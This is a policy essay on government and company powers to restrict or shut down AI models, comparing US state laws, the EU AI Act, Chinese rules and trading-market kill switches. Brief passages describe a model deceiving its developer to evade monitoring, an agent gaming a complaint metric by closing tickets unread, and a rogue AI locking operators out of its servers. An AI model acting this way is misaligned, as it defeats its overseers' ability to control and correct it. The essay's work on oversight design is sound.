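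### Shutdown and reporting duties in the states

California's SB 1047 would have required anyone training a model at a cost of more than $100 million to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would have held the switch, and the state's attorney general would have had to ask a court to intervene, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the bill as an attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

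Such a duty would have changed little in June 2026, because SB 1047 did not require the narrower restrictions that Anthropic could not apply.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and is mainly about transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

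SB 53's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already harmed someone. A loss of control, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have to report a working jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone, so California might learn of a flaw like the one Amazon reported only from the news.

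New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state gives an agency emergency power to withdraw a model. The reporting requirement may still lead companies to restrict access themselves, because a company that has to describe an incident to a regulator will probably want to say it has contained it.

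### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. These requests are in effect orders, because since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

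Article 93 doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm first, so the Commission could act on a serious jailbreak earlier than DHS could under Lieu's bill. But its procedure would probably be slower. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure, and the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to be heard, though in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

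A request under Article 93 concerns the EU market, so a company would usually comply with a regional block, the kind OpenAI used in Italy in 2023. The Act sets no standard for how well the block must work. If 10% of European users kept access through VPNs, the Commission would have to decide whether the company had complied.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, only implies that companies must be able to restrict a model. Those that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks become unacceptable, which they can hardly do without the infrastructure for it. The code also suggests limiting API access to vetted users and widening it gradually. But it sets no time limit for cutting off a user and doesn't require companies to test whether they can.

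The code is more exact about reporting. Signatories send a first report within 2 days of learning that a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, within 10 days for a death and within 15 days for other serious harm. These deadlines suit investigators who want to learn from an incident, but they are too long for a regulator trying to stop an attack, which could be over well before even the two-day report arrives.

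China's 2023 rules on generative AI services tie restrictions to particular users and functions more closely than the Western laws do. A provider that finds a user breaking the law must respond, for example by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service, and must keep records and report to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the incident. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

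Emergency guidance from TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, sets out a procedure for responding to generative AI incidents. The procedure grades incidents by severity and follows much the same four stages as O'Brien and colleagues' process. The guidance is not binding, but providers can use it to gauge what regulators expect.

The Chinese rules seem to be a good model for targeted restriction except in what they count as illegal. They ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, so a provider may have to use the same controls against a dissident as against a fraudster. Being able to restrict access narrowly reduces collateral loss, but it also makes it easier to silence one person or subject.

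### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The US executive branch has relied mostly on agreements with companies. In early August 2026 the leading developers accepted a framework under which they can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the briefing as saying that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the two terms that determine which models qualify. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) notes that companies' promises to show officials new models are voluntary and don't require a kill switch.

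On September 29 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

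Those standards could include the ability to restrict a model, which an auditor could then test. That would be quicker than waiting for Congress. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and an auditor may be reluctant to fail the company that hired it. The accord also gives users no right to challenge a restriction that the government requests informally.

### Who should be able to order a restriction

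Requiring companies to be able to restrict a model is much less controversial than letting the government order them to do it. Kennedy and Lieu both want companies to have a shutdown switch but disagree about who should use it. The sponsors of the House bill cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the poll measured support for the capability, not how many people would trust the government to use it.

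The best argument for a government power is that a company may refuse to withdraw a model, either to protect its revenue or because it can't easily judge threats that only intelligence agencies know about. If a developer and the government disagree during an attack, someone has to make the final decision. Supporters of the bill add that the government already has the power to shut models down, so the choice is whether that power has rules. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's version of this argument, that the United States can treat AI as a national security asset but has no coherent framework for when to do so or by what standard. Anthropic has also asked for a transparent process set out in law, even though the government could use it to withdraw Anthropic's own models.

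Critics reply that the proposed rules are too loose. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill names the official who would use it but is vague about when. The loss-of-control test doesn't require deaths, damage or even a risk of damage. For example, if a shop told an AI agent to answer customers' complaints and the agent started closing them unread to reduce the number outstanding, DHS could call this a covered incident because nobody intended the agent to pursue that goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in such a case, but a court would have to enforce it after the fact.

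A vague trigger matters more when the government has an opponent it may want to target. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the bill would give the power to an administration that had blacklisted Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left". The officials whom DHS must consult serve the same president, so they are a weak check. The bill also refers to accounts that the Homeland Security Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or a company's terms of service. After a real incident, a Secretary could try to include the account of a journalist who had criticized the government among those to be suspended.

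Foreign customers also have reason to worry. The Next Web cites a Reuters report from the day before Lieu introduced his bill, which said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told US diplomats to play down fears of an American kill switch over the world's AI. A power with published limits might reassure allies more than the June letter did, but allies have no vote on either and could not appeal under the bill.

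The procedure also gives the company little protection. It can appeal to DHS, but the appeal doesn't delay the order, an answer may take up to a week, and the company might never see the evidence if it is secret. A hearing could take longer than the attack, which justifies issuing the order first but not leaving it in force until a court ends it. US courts can already issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, but these normally expire within 14 days unless the court extends them. A shutdown order could likewise expire unless DHS persuaded a judge, in private if necessary, to extend it.

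Some opponents think a switch would make things worse. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out the people trying to stop it. The scenario shows a limit of any power to give orders, since DHS can order a company to act but can't restore the company's control of its machines. It is also a reason to require companies to maintain and prove a separate way in, which would make a lockout less likely.

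Congress could therefore require companies to build the controls without waiting for agreement on a power to order restrictions, roughly as Kennedy proposes but with Lieu's thresholds. Companies would need months to build them anyway. If Congress then created the power, it should cover credible threats of serious harm as well as harm already done, exclude unintended behaviour that threatens nobody, and let affected customers be heard. Congress should also stop officials from using export controls to get around those limits when they want to cut off a hosted model.

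## What a government requirement should specify

A law that requires companies to be able to restrict a model must also specify how fast a restriction must work, how many people it may wrongly cut off, and who has to prove that it works. Regulators have already made similar decisions for securities trading and driverless cars.

### Kill functionality in securities trading

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately "any or all" of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order and which trader, trading desk or client was responsible, which lets it cancel one client's orders and leave everyone else's in place. The article has applied since January 3, 2018, according to Better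 Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, allows a firm to use several systems and written procedures to withdraw its trading orders. The firm does not need one button connected to everything, but "a single decision" must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a less specific rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Under *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes, and to keep out anyone the broker hasn't approved. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule sets no time limit for stopping a faulty system.

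The rule had applied for more than a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused an old flag, which on the eighth server still switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

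An internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, managers could see a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly find its source, because the account mixed trades from several systems. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too.

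Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against treating the SEC's order as a full explanation of the accident. The SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken a rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Still, the facts in the order show that an annual review and a signature don't guarantee that anyone can stop the system. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the accident, but because of a drafting error it certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

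Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight either, because most of the damage came from orders that had already gone through. To address this, the EU regulation separately requires firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated person turns it back on.

### California's two-minute geofence

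Since July 1, 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order driverless cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. The official sends the company a message giving the area and how long the restriction will last. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, the company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area.

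The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so a car stuck in traffic could take 20 minutes to leave the area without the company missing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) drafted a definition that critics said went further than the statute, then narrowed the wording, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company can still lose part of its permit if its cars stay in or enter the area.

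The law also requires the company to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

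The same paper describes how the DMV had too few options in August 2023, when cars run by the company Cruise blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions. The DMV could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Since April 2026 it has been able to limit the size of a company's fleet and the areas, hours, road types or weather in which it operates. The company can ask the DMV to lift a limit by submitting data on how it fixed the problem.

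| | EU kill functionality | US market access rule | California geofence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any or all unexecuted orders | Orders over a limit, and unapproved people and accounts | One company's driverless cars in a named area |
| Who decides | The firm | The broker | Emergency officials |
| Time | Immediately; monitoring alerts within 5 seconds | No limit for a shutdown | 2 minutes to send the instruction |
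| Attribution | Algorithm, and trader, desk or client | Approved people and accounts | Each car, monitored continuously |
| Testing | Yearly, at twice the recent peak load | Yearly review and certificate | No geofence drill in the statute |

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Trading firms know far more about their clients than AI companies do about their users. Before an EU broker lets a client trade through its systems, it has to examine the client's ownership, trading history and controls. A model's provider may have only a user's email address. Such a provider could easily block one account, but it could not meet ESMA's "any subset" standard if the subset were "all foreign nationals". An AI rule therefore has to list the kinds of subset it covers.

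A car's location is also much easier to establish than a user's, because the car must track its position to drive, while the user may be masking theirs with a VPN.

Trading orders and roads are easier to classify than requests to an AI model. "Sell 500 shares" has one meaning, while "find the bug in this program" could come from the program's owner or from a thief. Stopping may also do more harm with AI, because a trader can usually resend a cancelled order, but a hospital that has built its software around a model may have nothing ready to replace it.

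### Which restrictions a company must be able to make

The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists accounts, users and "use patterns", but not regions or endpoints. A better rule would require a company to be able to restrict named accounts, declared groups such as vetted security staff, individual tools, classes of request, countries and endpoints. It should also require the company to be able to combine these restrictions, because blocking code execution in one country for everyone except vetted defenders does much less damage than blocking the whole country or removing the tool worldwide.

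Each condition on a long list adds code to maintain and another thing that can fail. But officials can restrict access first and shut models down only as a last resort, as Lieu (2026) recommends in *AI is already too powerful*, only if companies have already built the controls to do so. A fixed list could also go out of date, so a regulator could add new tools each year, as long as it gives companies several months to build each control.

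The figures below are suggestions for discussion and don't come from any law. The times are counted from when the company receives a valid order.

| Restriction | Company's own servers | Resellers | Leakage allowed in tests | Collateral loss allowed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts or groups | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | None | None |
| One tool | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | None | None |
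| One endpoint | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | None | None |
| One country | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1% | 1% |
| One class of request | 4 hours | 6 hours | 5% | 1% |
| Full shutdown | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | None | Not applicable |

### Time limits

The Act sets no deadline for carrying out a restriction. In the House's text of the bill, "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving records, notifying users and confirming compliance. Engineers need to know the time limit in advance, because a system that checks permissions once an hour can't suddenly check every minute. That is a drawback of having DHS choose a suitable time for each incident, which the Act's sponsors could argue for.

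A company rushing to meet a two-minute deadline might send an untested rule to every server and crash the service, as Google did by accident in June 2025. The deadline should therefore apply only to restrictions the company has already tested. Until a new restriction is ready, the company could use a broader one that it has already tested.

California's wording also shows why the rule must say what counts as meeting the deadline. An AI company could "issue direction" to its servers in one second while users kept working for another 20 minutes. The rule should require the company to block all new requests by the deadline, and set a separate time limit for stopping agents that are already running.

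An order should also have an end date. A California geofence has to state its initial duration, and officials can extend it. Even when officials can't tell at the start how long a security problem will last, they could begin with three days and extend the order if the evidence still supports it, which would make them look at the evidence again.

### Permitted errors

Allowing any leakage is politically awkward, because it means accepting that some of the people an order targets will keep access. If one of them is a foreign intelligence officer, 1% leakage may be far too much. But companies can't measure leakage exactly, so a limit of zero pushes them towards a full shutdown.

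The SEC's "reasonably designed" standard specifies no numbers. It can cover methods of evasion that nobody foresaw, and a broker doesn't break the rule merely because one bad order gets through. But a company learns whether its design was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

Combining the two would work better. The law could set numerical limits for tests and treat a company that meets them as compliant, even if individual users later get through. To test a national block, the company could send requests from connections inside the country. If its system refuses all 300 requests in a test, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of requests from that kind of connection get through. The test can't count people who disguise their location, so the company should estimate their number and report it separately. The official should consider that estimate before choosing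 a regional order.

Collateral loss needs a limit too, or a company could meet every leakage target by blocking everyone.

### Resellers

Under EU law, a broker that lets clients trade through its connection to an exchange must run its own checks on every client's orders, and only the broker may change the limits used in those checks. If clients let their own customers trade through the same connection, the broker must be able to tell those customers' orders apart, but the European Commission doesn't require it to know who the customers are. An AI rule could do the same by requiring business customers to use end-user codes, which are now optional.

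The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets a trading venue cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so, or after a regulator suspends trading. A government could similarly require a cloud company to withdraw a model when the developer can't be reached. The drawback is that more people could switch the model off by mistake.

Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, reads the Act as covering model developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, but not ordinary business users. That limit seems sensible, because a dentist's office with a booking chatbot shouldn't have to run an emergency desk. The duty to refuse requests should fall on whichever large company runs the endpoint, and the developer should have to give that company a tested way to receive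 instructions.

### Drills and proof

EU trading firms have to test their controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. They also have to test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. Waymo's 53-minute phone hold is a good reason to test phone contact in AI drills too.

Yearly testing would be too infrequent for AI models, which can be replaced within months, as when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 after about three. Companies should test each type of restriction every quarter and before any major release. Frequent drills could disrupt the service, and the EU regulation forbids stress tests that affect live trading. But a separate test system can miss faults that appear only at full scale, as OpenAI found in December 2024. A company could run heavy-load tests on separate machines and apply real restrictions to test accounts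 on the live service.

The chief executive should certify the results, because that gives a senior person a reason to ask questions. The reviews behind Knight's certificate mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. An AI company should instead have to submit measurements of when each test order arrived, when the last test request got through and how many harmless requests failed.

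A regulator could also run unannounced tests. It might send an order at 3am on a Sunday to remove one tool from 50 test accounts, then check every endpoint itself. The Act would have DHS verify compliance only after a real order, by which time a failure may already have killed people. If companies object that published results would help attackers, the regulator could publish how long each removal took and keep the details of the controls secret.

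### Essential services

A hospital, a power company or an emergency call centre might need more time than other customers to stop using a model. If they were exempted outright, many other businesses would claim to be essential too, and an attacker could try to take over an exempt account. An exemption would also leave a hospital using a model that might be giving dangerous advice.

A better requirement would make the provider move these customers to a fallback model, agreed on in advance, when a restriction begins. If switching immediately could hurt someone, the order could allow 30 minutes for a named task. The EU similarly requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

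The burden would fall on the provider and on customers, who would have to keep the fallback tested. A customer that refuses to do this shouldn't get the extra time.

### Objections to mandatory targeted controls

**The control system becomes a target.** Anyone who broke into it could cut off a company's rivals, disconnect a hospital or quietly restore access to a banned group. A simple shutdown switch carries some of this risk too, but people would notice its misuse within seconds, whereas they might not notice that one account had been restored. The EU regulation requires yearly simulated attacks and limits how many people hold critical access. An AI rule should do the same, and require two people to approve any large restriction or the removal of one. Attackers could also forge orders. California lets any police officer, dispatcher or first responder send a geofencing message, but for AI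 a handful of named officials would be enough, and the company should confirm each order through a second channel. With these precautions, the added risk seems smaller than the benefit.

**Separating users by nationality requires collecting everyone's identity.** The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the June 2026 shutdown would have been far smaller if Anthropic had held nationality records. But Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* warns that global law firms might have to decide which lawyers can use which tools by citizenship instead of role. These problems are serious enough that a general rule should not require companies to separate users by nationality. Companies could offer a voluntary nationality check to people who want to keep access during an order based on nationality. Such an order would still cut off most citizens, at least at first.

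**Officials will overuse a restriction that is easy to impose.** Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls the June order a lever that officials will be tempted to keep using. California's experience fits this worry. When the DMV could only suspend or revoke permits, it took formal action against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Such restraint protects companies, but it also left officials negotiating privately with Cruise when its cars were blocking fire crews.

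Published orders, automatic expiry and a right of appeal for the people affected would provide some of the protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" that Dario Amodei has asked for, according to Rozenshtein. These safeguards matter more for targeted orders than for full shutdowns, because fewer people will complain. If a government that once ordered a single shutdown affecting 50 million people instead orders 40 restrictions a year affecting 100,000 people each, the total falls to 4 million. But each order is small enough to go unreported, and some might target critics of the government.

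**Fixed costs favour large firms.** Bhargava expects opposition because the controls are costly to build and many existing systems lack them. If the controls cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 10% at one earning $50 million. A revenue threshold would spare the smaller company this expense, but it would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. Governments should at least require such a start-up to be able to shut down fully and block named accounts, which most hosted services can already do. Cloud companies could sell the other controls ready-made.

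**Withdrawal orders can't recall open-weight models.** Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* argues that restricting one provider sends demand to other models, including open ones that are beyond the reach of any order. It cites a 30% rise in the share price of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, when the company released a new model during the suspension, though one company's share price is weak evidence of where Fable users went. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, AI leaders and officials have been debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

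No rule on hosted services can stop people from switching to open models. Restricting a hosted model can still help when it is the most capable one available, since an attacker who has to use a weaker model is less dangerous. The restriction achieves little when an open model can do the same harm, and an official should have to consider whether one can before issuing the order. Narrow restrictions also give customers less reason to leave than a full shutdown does, so the risk of customers switching to open models is a better argument against broad orders than against the ability to make targeted ones.

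### Two rules applied to the June order

Suppose a provider has 10 million public users, of whom 3 million are US citizens or permanent residents living in the country. Another 100 vetted organisations use a version with fewer safeguards. The government then issues an order like the one of June 12, 2026, which requires a licence for foreign persons everywhere and for anyone outside the United States.

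Under a rule that requires only full shutdown, the provider switches the model off within five minutes on its own servers and within half an hour at its resellers. That is much faster than the four hours and forty minutes between Anthropic's order and the shutdown, which helps officials if the threat is real. But all 3 million people the order doesn't cover lose access, as do the vetted organisations' US staff.

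The targeted rule sets the same deadlines. If 600,000 of the 3 million have already verified their status voluntarily, the provider can keep serving those who also connect from inside the country, so collateral loss among the public falls from 100% to 80%. If another 600,000 verify in the first week, it falls to 60%. The vetted organisations keep access for the employees they have certified as US persons.

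That is a smaller improvement than supporters of targeted controls might hope for, and it depends on the law accepting a few mistakes. If the export rules still made it a crime to give even one foreign person access by mistake, a cautious company would probably still switch the model off for everyone.

The targeted rule helps much more if officials can order a provider to restrict a single capability. The problem reported in June was a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, so officials could have restricted cybersecurity capabilities for everyone outside the vetted organisations. A stricter classifier might have missed the reported method, and Anthropic took up to 18 days to train a new one. As a crude first step, the provider could send every request that contains computer code to an older model. If 30% of requests contain code, the other 70% would continue as before.

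| | Full shutdown only | Targeted rule, order based on nationality | Targeted rule, order based on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public users | All lose the model | Verified US persons in the country keep it | All keep it, but an older model handles code |
| Vetted organisations | All lose the model | Certified US staff keep it | All keep it |
| Leakage | None | False or mistaken certificates | Requests for code that the filter misses |
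| Collateral loss | 100% of US persons in the country | 80% of the public, falling as people verify | Harmless coding requests, about 30% of use |

The capability order would not have satisfied an official who feared that foreign spies would use the model for something other than code, or one who wanted the model withdrawn from everyone, as Lutnick's reported remark suggests. But under the targeted rule, an official who wanted a full shutdown would have had to order it openly and defend it, because the company could no longer be expected to shut everyone out for lack of a narrower tool.
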